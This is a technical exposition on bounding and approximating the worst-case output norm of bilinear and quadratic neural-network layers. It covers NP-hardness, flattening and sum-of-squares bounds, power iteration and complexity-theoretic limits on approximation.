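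This hardness result also concerns exact or very accurate values. When the largest clique grows from k to k + 1 points, N² rises by only 1/(k(k + 1)), so telling the two cases apart requires computing N to a relative accuracy of about 1/(2k²). Hillar and Lim conclude that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the spectral norm to within every relative error ε in time polynomial in both the size of the tensor and 1/ε. But a rough estimate is easy for these tensors. For every graph with at least one edge, N lies between 0.707 and 1, so guessing 0.84 is never off by more than 19%. Showing that coarse approximation is hard requires other constructions, which a later section covers.

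Nor does the theorem apply to any particular set of weights. It rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all layers (again, unless P = NP), but many individual layers are easy. Suppose one can colour the points of a graph with c colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Let sₐ be the total weight on colour a. Since every edge joins different colours,

yᵀAy ≤ (Σₐ sₐ)² − Σₐ sₐ² = 1 − Σₐ sₐ² ≤ 1 − 1/c.

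The colouring is thus a certificate that N² ≤ 1 − 1/c, and the bound is exact if c = ω. A perfect graph, and every smaller graph obtained by deleting points from it, has a colouring with c = ω. The largest clique in a perfect graph can be found in polynomial time. *A Sum of Squares Characterization of Perfect Graphs* (2021) shows that a graph is perfect exactly when certain non-negative polynomials derived from the Motzkin–Straus theorem are sums of squares. The 5-cycle is not perfect. It needs three colours, so the best colouring proves only that N² ≤ ⅔, although the true value is ½.

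No one has shown whether trained layers resemble the hard cases or the easy ones. Layers aren't trained to encode difficult graphs, but that alone doesn't make the norm easy to compute. Even a claim about random weights would need a different argument, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, gives an example of an assumption researchers use for random problems, Feige's hypothesis that certain randomly generated logic formulas are hard.

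People have solved large individual cases of NP-hard problems. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of length 855,597 through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Within three months, other researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. A similar effort might find the exact norm of one important layer, and if it stopped early, it would still give lower and upper bounds on the norm.

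NP-hard does not mean that a problem takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that in October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, whose running time scales roughly like exp(n/√(log n)). This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT requires exponential time. The new running time is still far from polynomial, and Hillar and Lim point out that researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

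Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, so the hardness of computing N remains conditional on P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic version of that inequality, VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that this result rules out computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. It doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques or for the worst-case output norm.

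## Which upper bounds on the norm can be computed, and how loose are they?

Several upper bounds on the worst-case output norm N take only seconds to compute, even for the layers of a large language model. The tightest of these come from flattening the interaction tensor into a matrix. A sum-of-squares relaxation is never looser than the flattening bounds and is often much tighter, but solving it for a layer with 512 inputs would take far more computation than is feasible.

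The previous section's 5-cycle layer has one output √2·xᵢxᵢ₊₁ for each pair of neighbours in a ring of five inputs. It is a good test case because we know that its N is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

### One output at a time

Write σ(Q) for the spectral norm of a matrix and ‖Q‖_F for its Frobenius norm. On a unit input, output k has absolute value at most σ(Qₖ). This is at most ‖Qₖ‖_F, because ‖Qₖ‖_F² is the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. Therefore

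N ≤ √(Σₖ σ(Qₖ)²) ≤ √(Σₖ ‖Qₖ‖_F²) = ‖B‖.

The middle expression, the slice bound, combines the separate output bounds as described earlier, and computing it requires solving one eigenvalue problem per output. It is exact only if the same input maximizes the absolute value of every output. The Frobenius norm on the right can be computed without eigenvalues, but it is exact only for layers of the form f(x) = c(vᵀx)²u, with fixed vectors u and v. For the 5-cycle, the slice bound is √(5/2) ≈ 1.58, as in the previous section's table, and the Frobenius norm is √5 ≈ 2.24.

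Bounding the outputs in larger groups tightens the slice bound. *On decomposability and subdifferential of the tensor nuclear norm* (2025) cites a theorem that when a tensor is cut into blocks, its spectral norm is at least the largest block norm and at most the square root of the sum of the squared block norms. For example, the 5-cycle's outputs can be split into three consecutive edges and the other two. Each group is a path, whose largest clique is a single edge, so each has norm 0.707 and the combined bound is √(½ + ½) = 1. The method requires a bound on each group's norm, which a grid of directions can supply when the groups are small.

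### Two flattenings

The output flattening bound is the largest singular value of the m × n² matrix whose kth row lists the entries of Q_k. Multiplying this matrix on the left by uᵀ, for a unit direction u, gives the entries of Q_u in a row. The largest singular value is therefore the maximum of ‖Q_u‖_F over all u, which is at least N, the maximum of σ(Q_u). It can be computed as √λ_max(G), where G is the m × m matrix whose entry G_kl is the sum of the products of matching entries of Q_k and Q_l.

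The input flattening puts the matrices Qₖ on top of one another, which gives an mn × n matrix. For a unit input, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (xᵀQₖx)² ≤ ‖Qₖx‖², so

‖f(x)‖² ≤ Σₖ ‖Qₖx‖² = xᵀ(Σₖ Qₖ²)x ≤ λ_max(Σₖ Qₖ²),

and the bound is √λ_max(ΣQₖ²).

The output flattening is exact when some u that maximises ‖Q_u‖_F gives a Q_u with only one nonzero eigenvalue. The earlier example f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₁²) meets this condition, so the output flattening gives the true norm of 1, while the input flattening gives 1.12. The input flattening is exact for every layer with a single output. More generally, it is exact when ΣQₖ² has a top eigenvector x for which Q₁x, …, Q_m x are all multiples of one vector.

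Either flattening can give a much looser bound than the other. For the single output ‖x‖², the interaction matrix is the identity, so the output flattening gives √n and the input flattening gives the true value, 1. For the graph layer of a star, in which one point has edges to d others, the output flattening gives 1 and the input flattening gives √(d/2), while N is 0.707. *Operator Norm Inequalities between Tensor Unfoldings on the Partition Lattice* (Wang, Dao Duc and colleagues, 2016) studies all the ways to flatten a tensor with any number of indices. Merging more indices never lowers the spectral norm, and merging all of them gives the Frobenius norm.

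It makes sense to compute both flattenings and keep the smaller bound, which also makes the slice bound and the Frobenius norm unnecessary. The largest eigenvalue of a sum of symmetric matrices is at most the sum of their largest eigenvalues, so the input flattening's bound never exceeds the slice bound, which never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

For the 5-cycle, both G and ΣQₖ² are the identity matrix, so both flattenings give a bound of 1, which is 41% too high. The flattening bounds are closer for a 2 × 2 × 3 tensor with spectral norm 6.77, an example from Qi and Hu's *Spectral Norm and Nuclear Norm of a Third Order Tensor* (2019). This tensor isn't symmetric, so it has three different flattenings, which give 7.29, 7.89 and 8.25. Its Frobenius norm is 9.54.

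### Bounds from P, W and V alone

One can also bound N without any interaction matrices. For a unit input, no entry of Wx is larger than the length of the longest row of W, and Vx has length at most σ(V), so

N ≤ σ(P) · maxₐ ‖wₐ‖ · σ(V).

The earlier unit-by-unit bound for a single direction also extends to the whole output. With pₐ for the a-th column of P, it becomes

N ≤ Σₐ ‖pₐ‖ · ½(‖wₐ‖‖vₐ‖ + |wₐᵀvₐ|).

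For the 5-cycle, the product bound is √2 ≈ 1.41 and the unit-by-unit bound is 3.54. The product bound also depends on how training split each unit's scale between W and V. Doubling one row of W and halving the matching row of V raises the product bound to 2.83.

Neither bound can beat the flattenings. Let c = Pᵀu. Symmetrising a matrix never raises its Frobenius norm, so

‖Q_u‖_F ≤ ‖Wᵀdiag(c)V‖_F ≤ ‖Wᵀdiag(c)‖_F · σ(V) ≤ ‖c‖ · maxₐ ‖wₐ‖ · σ(V).

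Since ‖c‖ is at most σ(P), the output flattening is at most the product bound. The input flattening is exact for a single hidden unit and obeys the triangle inequality, so it is at most the unit-by-unit bound.

The factors also give the flattenings without the full tensor. For the output flattening, G = PKPᵀ with

K = ½[(WWᵀ) ⊙ (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) ⊙ (VWᵀ)],

and a similar formula gives ΣQₖ². At a trillion operations per second, the hypothetical LLaMA-3-8B with bilinear layers would need about 7 seconds per layer for the output flattening and 13 for the input flattening. There is little reason to settle for the weaker bounds.

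### The sum-of-squares relaxation

The sum-of-squares relaxation finds the smallest t for which t‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² is a sum of squared polynomials. Like the certificate in the first section, this sum proves a bound, which here is N ≤ √t.

The triangle layer, with outputs √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₂x₃ and √2·x₁x₃, has a certificate short enough to find by hand:

⅔‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = ⅓[(x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₂² − x₃²)² + (x₁² − x₃²)²].

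On both sides, each xᵢ⁴ has coefficient ⅔ and each xᵢ²xⱼ² has coefficient −⅔. The certificate proves that N ≤ √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, which is the true value of N. Both flattenings give an upper bound of 1 for this layer.

The relaxation is never looser than either flattening, because each flattening bound already comes with a sum of squares. Let F be the m × n² matrix of the output flattening, α its largest singular value, and z the list of all n² products xᵢxⱼ. Then ‖z‖² = ‖x‖⁴ and f(x) = Fz, so

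α²‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = zᵀ(α²I − FᵀF)z.

The matrix in brackets is positive semidefinite, which makes the right-hand side a sum of squares. For the input flattening, let β = λ_max(ΣQₖ²). Then

β‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = ‖x‖² · xᵀ(βI − ΣQₖ²)x + Σₖ [‖x‖²‖Qₖx‖² − (xᵀQₖx)²].

The first term is a product of two sums of squares, so it is a sum of squares. The expression in each square bracket is also a sum of squares, since ‖x‖²‖y‖² − (xᵀy)² equals the sum of (xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ)² over all pairs i < j.

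The relaxation is exact for layers with at most three inputs, because every non-negative homogeneous polynomial of degree 4 in three variables is a sum of squares, as Hilbert proved in 1888. With more inputs, it may not be exact.

### The 5-cycle and the theta number

Let yᵢ = xᵢ², let J be the matrix of all ones, and let A be the adjacency matrix of the 5-cycle. Then

t‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖² = yᵀ(tJ − A)y.

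By a theorem of Choi and Lam, a polynomial of this form is a sum of squares exactly when its matrix, here tJ − A, is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. By symmetry, we can let the second matrix have the same number c ≥ 0 for every pair that isn't joined by an edge, and zeros elsewhere. What remains of tJ − A has the eigenvalues

5t − 2 − 2c (once), 1.618c − 0.618 (twice) and 1.618 − 0.618c (twice).

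The second of these requires c ≥ 0.382, and the first then requires t ≥ 0.553. The bound on N is √0.553 ≈ 0.744, about 5% above the true value.

This agrees with a classical result about graphs. For any graph layer, the smallest t is 1 − 1/ϑ′, where ϑ′ is Schrijver's version of the Lovász theta number for the complementary graph, which has edges exactly where the original has none. The theta number is an upper bound on the size of the largest set of points with no edges between them, and it can be computed by semidefinite programming. The complement of a 5-cycle is another 5-cycle, and *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (Shen and Zhong, 2026) gives ϑ′ = √5 for this graph. The bound is therefore √(1 − 1/√5) ≈ 0.744.

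Certifying the true value requires t = ½, which makes the entries of the matrix 2(tJ − A) equal to −1 for each edge and 1 everywhere else. *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph* (2023) notes that this is the Horn matrix, up to the numbering of the points. It is the standard example of a matrix H that satisfies yᵀHy ≥ 0 whenever y has no negative entries but is not the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a non-negative one. No such matrix exists for four or fewer points, so the 5-cycle is the smallest graph for which the relaxation fails.

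### Higher levels

One can strengthen the relaxation by multiplying by a power of ‖x‖² first. Level r finds the smallest t for which

‖x‖²ʳ(t‖x‖⁴ − ‖f(x)‖²)

is a sum of squares. Level zero is the relaxation just described. Raising the level never makes the bound worse, because the product of ‖x‖² and a sum of squares is again a sum of squares.

Level one is exact for the 5-cycle. With the indices running around the ring, the certificate is

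‖x‖²(‖x‖⁴ − 2‖f(x)‖²) = Σᵢ xᵢ²(xᵢ² + xᵢ₊₂² + xᵢ₊₃² − xᵢ₊₁² − xᵢ₋₁²)² + 4Σᵢ xᵢ²xᵢ₊₁²xᵢ₊₃².

Every term on the right is a square, so ‖f(x)‖² ≤ ½‖x‖⁴. As a check, if all the xᵢ are 1, the left-hand side is 5(25 − 20) = 25 and the right-hand side is 5 + 20 = 25. *Exactness of Parrilo's conic approximations for copositive matrices* (2021) shows that any certificate of this form must use the five squares in the first sum.

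*Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Copositive Matrices via Recursive Identities* (Baek and Vargas, 2026) uses a more general form of this identity to prove a 2002 conjecture by de Klerk and Pasechnik. For graph layers, this means the relaxation is exact by level ω − 1, where ω is the size of the largest clique. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced the identity and most of the original proof. For perfect graphs, the relaxation is already exact at level zero, which is why the triangle's certificate needed no multiplier.

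Other layers may need higher levels, even with only five inputs. Shen and Zhong scale the Horn matrix H by the numbers d = (¼, 4, 1, 1, 1). From their matrix, one can build a layer whose outputs are weighted products xᵢxⱼ, with

‖f(x)‖² = 16‖x‖⁴ − Σᵢⱼ dᵢdⱼHᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ².

The subtracted sum is never negative and is zero for some inputs, so N is exactly 4. Shen and Zhong's certificates imply that level one gives at least 4.0004 and level two at most 4.00002. The gap is tiny, but no fixed level is exact for all layers with five inputs.

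For layers in general, the bounds converge to N as the level rises. Ghosh (2026) reports in *Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere* that the error shrinks with the square of the degree, but the theorem applies only when the degree is at least a constant multiple of the number of inputs.

### Why the relaxation doesn't scale

To search for a sum of squares, a solver uses the list z of all distinct products xᵢxⱼ. A polynomial of degree 4 is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀGz for some positive semidefinite matrix G, called a Gram matrix. Many matrices G give the same polynomial, because a term like x₁²x₂² is both the product of x₁² and x₂² and the square of x₁x₂, so its coefficient can be split between different entries of G. Finding a split that makes G positive semidefinite is a semidefinite program.

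With n inputs, z has n(n + 1)/2 entries. At n = 512 that is 131,328, so G has about 17 billion entries and needs 138 gigabytes in double precision. G also has to satisfy about 2.9 billion equations, one for each monomial of degree 4. Lovitz and Johnston (2023), in *A hierarchy of eigencomputations for polynomial optimization on the sphere*, could run a relaxation of this kind one level higher, at level one, with at most 23 variables on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. At that level, G would have 22.5 million rows for n = 512. Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026) note in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* that, in general, the size of the program grows like n to a power proportional to the degree.

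Graph layers are easier because each xᵢ appears only to even powers in ‖f(x)‖². Changing the sign of any input leaves the polynomial unchanged, so G splits into small blocks. For the 5-cycle, G has 15 rows and splits into one 5 × 5 block and ten 1 × 1 blocks. Trained layers generally don't have this symmetry.

Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. For a layer with 512 inputs, the check requires a Cholesky factorisation of a matrix with 131,328 rows. This takes about 750 trillion operations, or 13 minutes at a trillion per second. If someone found a suitable G by some other method, it could therefore be verified on a single large machine.

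A solver's answer must be repaired before it counts as a proof. If t is exactly N², G must have an eigenvalue of zero, which causes the same rounding problem as in the single-direction certificate. Shen and Zhong had this problem with the scaled Horn matrices and solved it by leaving a little slack. Here, that means raising t slightly. They then rounded G to fractions and corrected the remaining mismatch in each coefficient by spreading it over the entries of G that contribute to that coefficient. Their largest certificates have 210 rows, and a separate program checks them in exact arithmetic.

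### Eigenvalues instead of semidefinite programs

Lovitz and Johnston avoid the search by fixing one particular Gram matrix, the most symmetric one. For a bilinear layer, their first level replaces the input x by a symmetric matrix X and maximises the ratio g(X)/e(X), where

g(X) = ⅓ Σₖ [(tr QₖX)² + 2 tr(QₖXQₖX)] and e(X) = ⅓[(tr X)² + 2‖X‖_F²].

If X = xxᵀ, then g(X) = ‖f(x)‖² and e(X) = ‖x‖⁴, so the largest value of g(X)/e(X) is at least N². It may be larger because X can be any symmetric matrix, not only one of the form xxᵀ. Both g and e are quadratic in the entries of X, so finding this largest value is an eigenvalue problem.

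Higher levels replace X with symmetric arrays that have more indices. For the 5-cycle, the first level gives a bound of 1 and the second gives 0.836. At the same degree, these bounds are never tighter than the sum-of-squares bounds, which allow any Gram matrix. The first-level bound can be tighter or looser than the flattening bounds. For the earlier layer whose outputs trace the unit circle, it gives the exact value of 1, while both flattenings give √2. But for the single output √2·x₁x₂, it gives 1, while the input flattening gives the exact value of 0.707.

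Lovitz and Johnston computed bounds for dense polynomials of degree 4 with more than 90 variables. A method based on linear programming reached 58 variables on the same computer, with much worse bounds. The structure of a bilinear layer makes larger cases feasible. At n = 512, an iterative eigenvalue solver doesn't need the full matrix written out, and each multiplication takes well under a second. Certifying the result still requires the 13-minute factorisation.

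Their hierarchy converges to the true value, but the guarantee is weak at practical sizes. For a three-way tensor with Frobenius norm 1 and dimensions of at most n, they prove that a version designed for tensors has an error of at most about 68n/(k + 1) at level k. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at n = 512 would take about 350,000 levels.

### Lower bounds from power iteration

To find out how loose an upper bound is for a particular layer, one can compare it with a lower bound. A common method, alternating power iteration, is a version of the earlier alternating search that needs no eigenvectors. It keeps three unit vectors u, x and y and tries to make xᵀQ_u y large. It updates each vector in turn to the best choice given the other two:

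- u becomes the vector with entries xᵀQₖy, rescaled to length 1;
- x becomes Q_u y, rescaled;
- y becomes Q_u x, rescaled.

The value of xᵀQ_u y is always a valid lower bound on N, and no update after the first lowers it. In a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, one round takes about 31 million operations. Running a hundred rounds from each of a thousand starting points would take about three seconds.

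The result depends on the starting point. On the 5-cycle, if all entries of x and y start equal, symmetry keeps them equal and the value stays at √(2/5) ≈ 0.632. Hu and colleagues suggest starting from the top singular vectors of each slice, which guarantees a result at least as large as the largest slice norm. On the 5-cycle, this gives 0.707 immediately.

Even if a thousand starting points agree, they may all have missed the maximum. Consider a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs,

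f(x) = (1.1x₁², x₂², x₃², …, x₄₀₉₆²),

for which N is 1.1. If x and y start out equal, the iteration ends at a single input axis, the one for which |xᵢ| was largest at the start, with |x₁| counted 1.1 times. Fewer than one random start in a thousand ends at the first axis, and all the others give 1. Both flattenings, on the other hand, give exactly 1.1, and with a slice's singular vectors as the starting point the iteration finds this value too.

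### How the bounds compare

The table lists the results for the 5-cycle and the time each method needs, at a trillion operations per second, for a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units.

| Method | Result for the 5-cycle | Error | Work for the larger layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit-by-unit sum | N ≤ 3.54 | +400% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Frobenius norm | N ≤ 2.24 | +216% | under 0.1 seconds |
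| Slice bound | N ≤ 1.58 | +124% | under 1 second |
| Product of factor norms | N ≤ 1.41 | +100% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Output flattening | N ≤ 1 | +41% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Input flattening | N ≤ 1 | +41% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Lovitz and Johnston, first level | N ≤ 1 | +41% | 13 minutes to certify |
| Lovitz and Johnston, second level | N ≤ 0.836 | +18% | matrix with 22.5 million rows |
| Sum of squares, level zero | N ≤ 0.744 | +5% | semidefinite program with 131,328 rows |
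| Sum of squares, level one | N ≤ 0.707 | exact | semidefinite program with 22.5 million rows |
| Power iteration, equal entries | N ≥ 0.632 | −11% | under 0.1 seconds |
| Power iteration, slice starts | N ≥ 0.707 | exact | a few seconds |

The differences can be much larger in big layers. For an n × n × n tensor with independent Gaussian entries, Ghosh reports that the spectral norm grows like √n, while the level-zero sum-of-squares bound grows like n^¾, apart from logarithmic factors. Each flattening is an n × n² random matrix, whose largest singular value grows like n. If we ignore constants and logarithms, at n = 512 the sum-of-squares bound would be about 5 times too high and the flattening bounds about 23 times too high.

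## How closely can an efficient algorithm approximate the norm?

For bilinear layers in general, the best known polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of about √(n/log n) of the worst-case output norm N, where n is the number of inputs. For quadratic layers, an algorithm from 2026 comes within a factor of about n^(1/4). Nobody knows whether a constant factor is possible. Assuming only P ≠ NP, researchers have ruled out only factors extremely close to 1. Ruling out larger factors has required stronger assumptions, one of which was disproved in October 2026.

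Here an algorithm approximates N within a factor γ if it returns a number between N and γN.

### Quadratic layers and the 2→4 norm

Take a quadratic layer (W = V) and let P be the identity, so that output a is (wₐᵀx)². Write ‖z‖₄ for the fourth-power norm (Σₐ zₐ⁴)^(1/4). Then

‖f(x)‖² = Σₐ (wₐᵀx)⁴ = ‖Wx‖₄⁴.

The 2→4 norm of W is the largest value of ‖Wx‖₄ over unit vectors x, so N is the square of that norm. *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (Barak, Brandão and colleagues, 2014) proves the same identity for the tensor that stacks the matrices wₐwₐᵀ, which is this layer's interaction tensor. An algorithm that approximates the 2→4 norm within a factor γ therefore approximates N within a factor γ².

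The 2→4 norm measures how far an input can concentrate the layer's activity on a few hidden units. Among vectors z of length 1 with h entries, ‖z‖₄² is 1/√h if all the entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For example, let W have the columns ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). The input (1, 0) spreads the activity evenly over four hidden units, giving an output norm of ½. The input (1, 1)/√2 puts all of it on two of them, giving an output norm of 0.707, the maximum for this layer.

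Quadratic layers are a special case of bilinear layers, so a proof that the norm is hard to approximate for quadratic layers also applies to bilinear layers. But algorithms for the 2→4 norm don't automatically extend to all bilinear layers.

### What the fast bounds guarantee

The output flattening bound from the previous section is the largest ‖Q_u‖_F over all output directions u. It is at most √n times N for every bilinear layer, because Q_u has n eigenvalues and none is larger than N in magnitude. The factor √n is 64 at n = 4,096, and a layer whose single output is ‖x‖² reaches it.

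General results about polynomials give slightly better guarantees. For polynomials of degree d on the unit sphere, Ghosh reports a factor of n^(d/2−1) from He, Li and Zhang (2010) and (n/log n)^(d/2−1) from So (2011), both up to constants that depend on d. The squared output norm has degree 4, so after taking square roots the factors for N are √n and √(n/log n). Treating a three-way tensor as a cubic gives the same exponents. The second factor is about 22 at n = 4,096, ignoring constants.

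For quadratic layers, even the crude product bound has a useful guarantee. With W = V and P = I it is maxₐ‖wₐ‖ · σ(W). Pointing x along the longest row of W shows that N ≥ maxₐ‖wₐ‖². Pointing it along the top singular vector makes Wx as long as σ(W), and since ‖z‖₄² ≥ ‖z‖²/√h for any z with h entries, N ≥ σ(W)²/√h. Multiplying these two inequalities gives

maxₐ‖wₐ‖ · σ(W) ≤ h^(1/4) · N.

*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) credits this kind of argument to Steinberg. The output flattening never exceeds the product bound, so it has the same guarantee. With 16,384 hidden units, the factor is about 11, much better than 64.

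### A better factor for quadratic layers

Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm approximates the 2→4 norm within a factor of n^(1/8). Earlier work by Guth, Maldague and Urschel gives n^(1/6), and Hopkins and Tiegel's baseline, which is the output flattening bound in different notation, gives n^(1/4). The factors for N are the squares of these, so at n = 4,096 they are about 8, 16 and 64 respectively, ignoring constants.

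The algorithm computes eigenvalues of a specially constructed family of matrices, which takes on the order of h²n² + hn³ operations. If the hidden constant were 1, a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units would take between one and two seconds at a trillion operations per second. The algorithm also finds an input whose output norm is at least N/n^(1/4), up to constants. Hopkins and Tiegel show that their approach cannot achieve a better exponent. They leave open whether another polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a factor of n^ε for every ε > 0.

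For layers with the proportions of a transformer, though, the older method has the better guarantee. Guth, Maldague and Urschel's factor for the 2→4 norm is h^(1/12), where h is the number of rows of W. The n^(1/6) figure comes from first compressing a very tall W to about n² rows, which changes ‖Wx‖₄ by at most a constant factor. A layer with four hidden units per input needs no compression, so the factor for N is h^(1/6). The new algorithm's guarantee is better only if h is more than n^(3/2), or about 262,000 hidden units at n = 4,096.

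| Method | Layers covered | Factor for N, constants aside | At n = 4,096 and h = 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output flattening | All | √n | 64 |
| So's algorithm | All | √(n/log n) | 22 |
| Output flattening | Quadratic, P = I | Smaller of √n and h^(1/4) | 11 |
| Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm | Quadratic, P = I | n^(1/4) | 8 |
| Guth, Maldague and Urschel's method | Quadratic, P = I | h^(1/6) | 5 |

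These factors are worst cases over all layers. A bound can be much closer for a particular layer, but some layers come near these factors. Suppose W has far more than n² rows with independent standard Gaussian entries. Then N is about √(3h), because the fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3, while the output flattening is about √(h(n + 2)), which is 37 times too high at n = 4,096. The sum-of-squares relaxation does much better. Barak and colleagues prove that it is within a constant factor of the true value for random matrices with at least a constant times n² log n rows.

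### What P ≠ NP rules out

The limits on polynomial-time algorithms depend on what one is willing to assume.

| Assumption | What it rules out in polynomial time | Is the assumption true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P ≠ NP | Factors extremely close to 1 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Every constant factor | No |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Every constant factor | Open |
| Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis and P ≠ NP | Every constant factor | Open |
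| A low-degree conjecture | Factors well below n^(1/4), for general symmetric tensors | Open |
| None | Every constant factor, but only for sum-of-squares relaxations | — |

Barak and colleagues start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for s variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. They turn each such list, called a formula, into a matrix of polynomial size whose 2→4 norm is at least C if the formula is satisfiable and at most c otherwise. The ratio C/c is about 1 + 1/s, and logarithmic factors bring it even closer to 1. With a thousand variables, C and c differ by about a tenth of a percent or less. Like the clique reduction in the earlier section on NP-hardness, this reduction rules out only very accurate approximation.

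Tensor powers can widen such a gap. The kth tensor power of W is the matrix of all products of k entries of W, one from each of k copies. It has hᵏ rows and nᵏ columns, and its norm N is the kth power of W's. Turning a gap of 1 + 1/s into a factor of 2 requires k to be roughly as large as s, which makes the matrix exponentially large. The reduction then takes too long to prove NP-hardness.

The same trick shows that if some polynomial-time algorithm approximates N within a constant factor for quadratic layers, then every constant factor above 1 is achievable in polynomial time. For example, suppose an algorithm could approximate N within a factor of 10. Applying it to the 232nd tensor power and taking the 232nd root of the result would approximate N within 1%. The running time would still be polynomial, though impractically long.

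### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

To rule out constant-factor approximation, Barak and colleagues use a different reduction, which produces a large gap directly. Its matrix has about exp(√s) rows, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the 2→4 norm within any constant factor would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√s time.

That would have contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cs) time for some constant c > 0. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it in October 2026. The Standard quotes Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, as feeling "vindicated".

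Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new algorithms take 2^(O(s log log s/√(log s))) time. The exponent grows more slowly than s, which is just enough to refute the hypothesis. Majdoddin estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would beat older methods for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

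A 2^√s algorithm would be a far bigger advance, so the argument about the 2→4 norm needs only a weaker assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is enough. Its 3-SAT version is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(s^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0, where s counts both variables and conditions. Brunner and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to the original, which concerns formulas with conditions of any length. They also show that, under this hypothesis, a reduction with a gap still rules out polynomial-time approximation if it takes at most 2^(s^α) time for some α < 1. They don't discuss the 2→4 norm, but its reduction meets their condition for any α slightly above ½. Counting conditions in s doesn't affect this, because Barak and colleagues use formulas in which the numbers of variables and conditions are proportional.

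In fact, nothing in the original theorem is lost. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a matrix of size M, no algorithm achieves a factor of exp((log M)^ε) in time M^((log M)^δ) when 2ε + δ < 1. Such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in about

exp(s^((1+δ)/(2−2ε)))

time, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The power of s is less than 1 exactly when 2ε + δ < 1, so the algorithm would violate the Satisfiability Hypothesis too. With δ = 0, this rules out some growing factors in polynomial time as well as all constant ones.

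*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that the new algorithms do not save a fixed power in the exponent, so they leave the new assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, intact. Majdoddin also proves that one class of algorithms resembling Anthropic's cannot save a fixed power. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but the proof does not cover other kinds of algorithms. The hypothesis could still fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did after more than 25 years.

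This has little bearing on layers of practical size. Even if we ignore the logarithmic factors, a matrix with 4,096 rows can encode a formula with only about 69 variables, since √69 ≈ log 4,096. Ordinary software solves such formulas easily.

### Small-set expansion

Another argument against constant factors comes from graphs. Take a graph in which every point has the same number of edges. A small set of points expands if most of the edges from its points lead out of the set. The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, which Raghavendra and Steurer proposed in 2010, states that for every η > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of graph with n points:

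- some set of δn points has at most a fraction η of its edges leading out;
- every set of δn points has at least a fraction 1 − η of its edges leading out.

To connect this to quadratic layers, let v be the unit vector with equal entries on a set of δn points and zeros elsewhere. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix divided by the number of edges at each point, so its eigenvalues are at most 1. Then vᵀAv is the fraction of the set's edges that stay inside it. If a fraction η leaves the set, then vᵀAv = 1 − η, and at least 1 − 2η of the squared length of v lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least ½.

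Let W be the projection onto the span of those eigenvectors. W barely changes v, which is concentrated on a few entries, and the output norm at v is at least (1 − 2η)²/√(δn). For small δ this is much larger than 1/√n, the output norm when Wx is a unit vector spread evenly over all the points. Conversely, Barak and colleagues prove that if all small enough sets expand almost completely, N is at most a constant times 1/√n. A constant-factor approximation of N would therefore be enough to tell whether a graph has a very small set that doesn't expand.

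Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm isn't accurate enough to refute the hypothesis, which concerns sets that contain a constant fraction of the points. If the eigenvectors span D dimensions, the algorithm can detect sets that contain a fraction D^(−1/2) of the points. An older algorithm designed for graphs handles larger sets, up to a fraction D^(−1/3).

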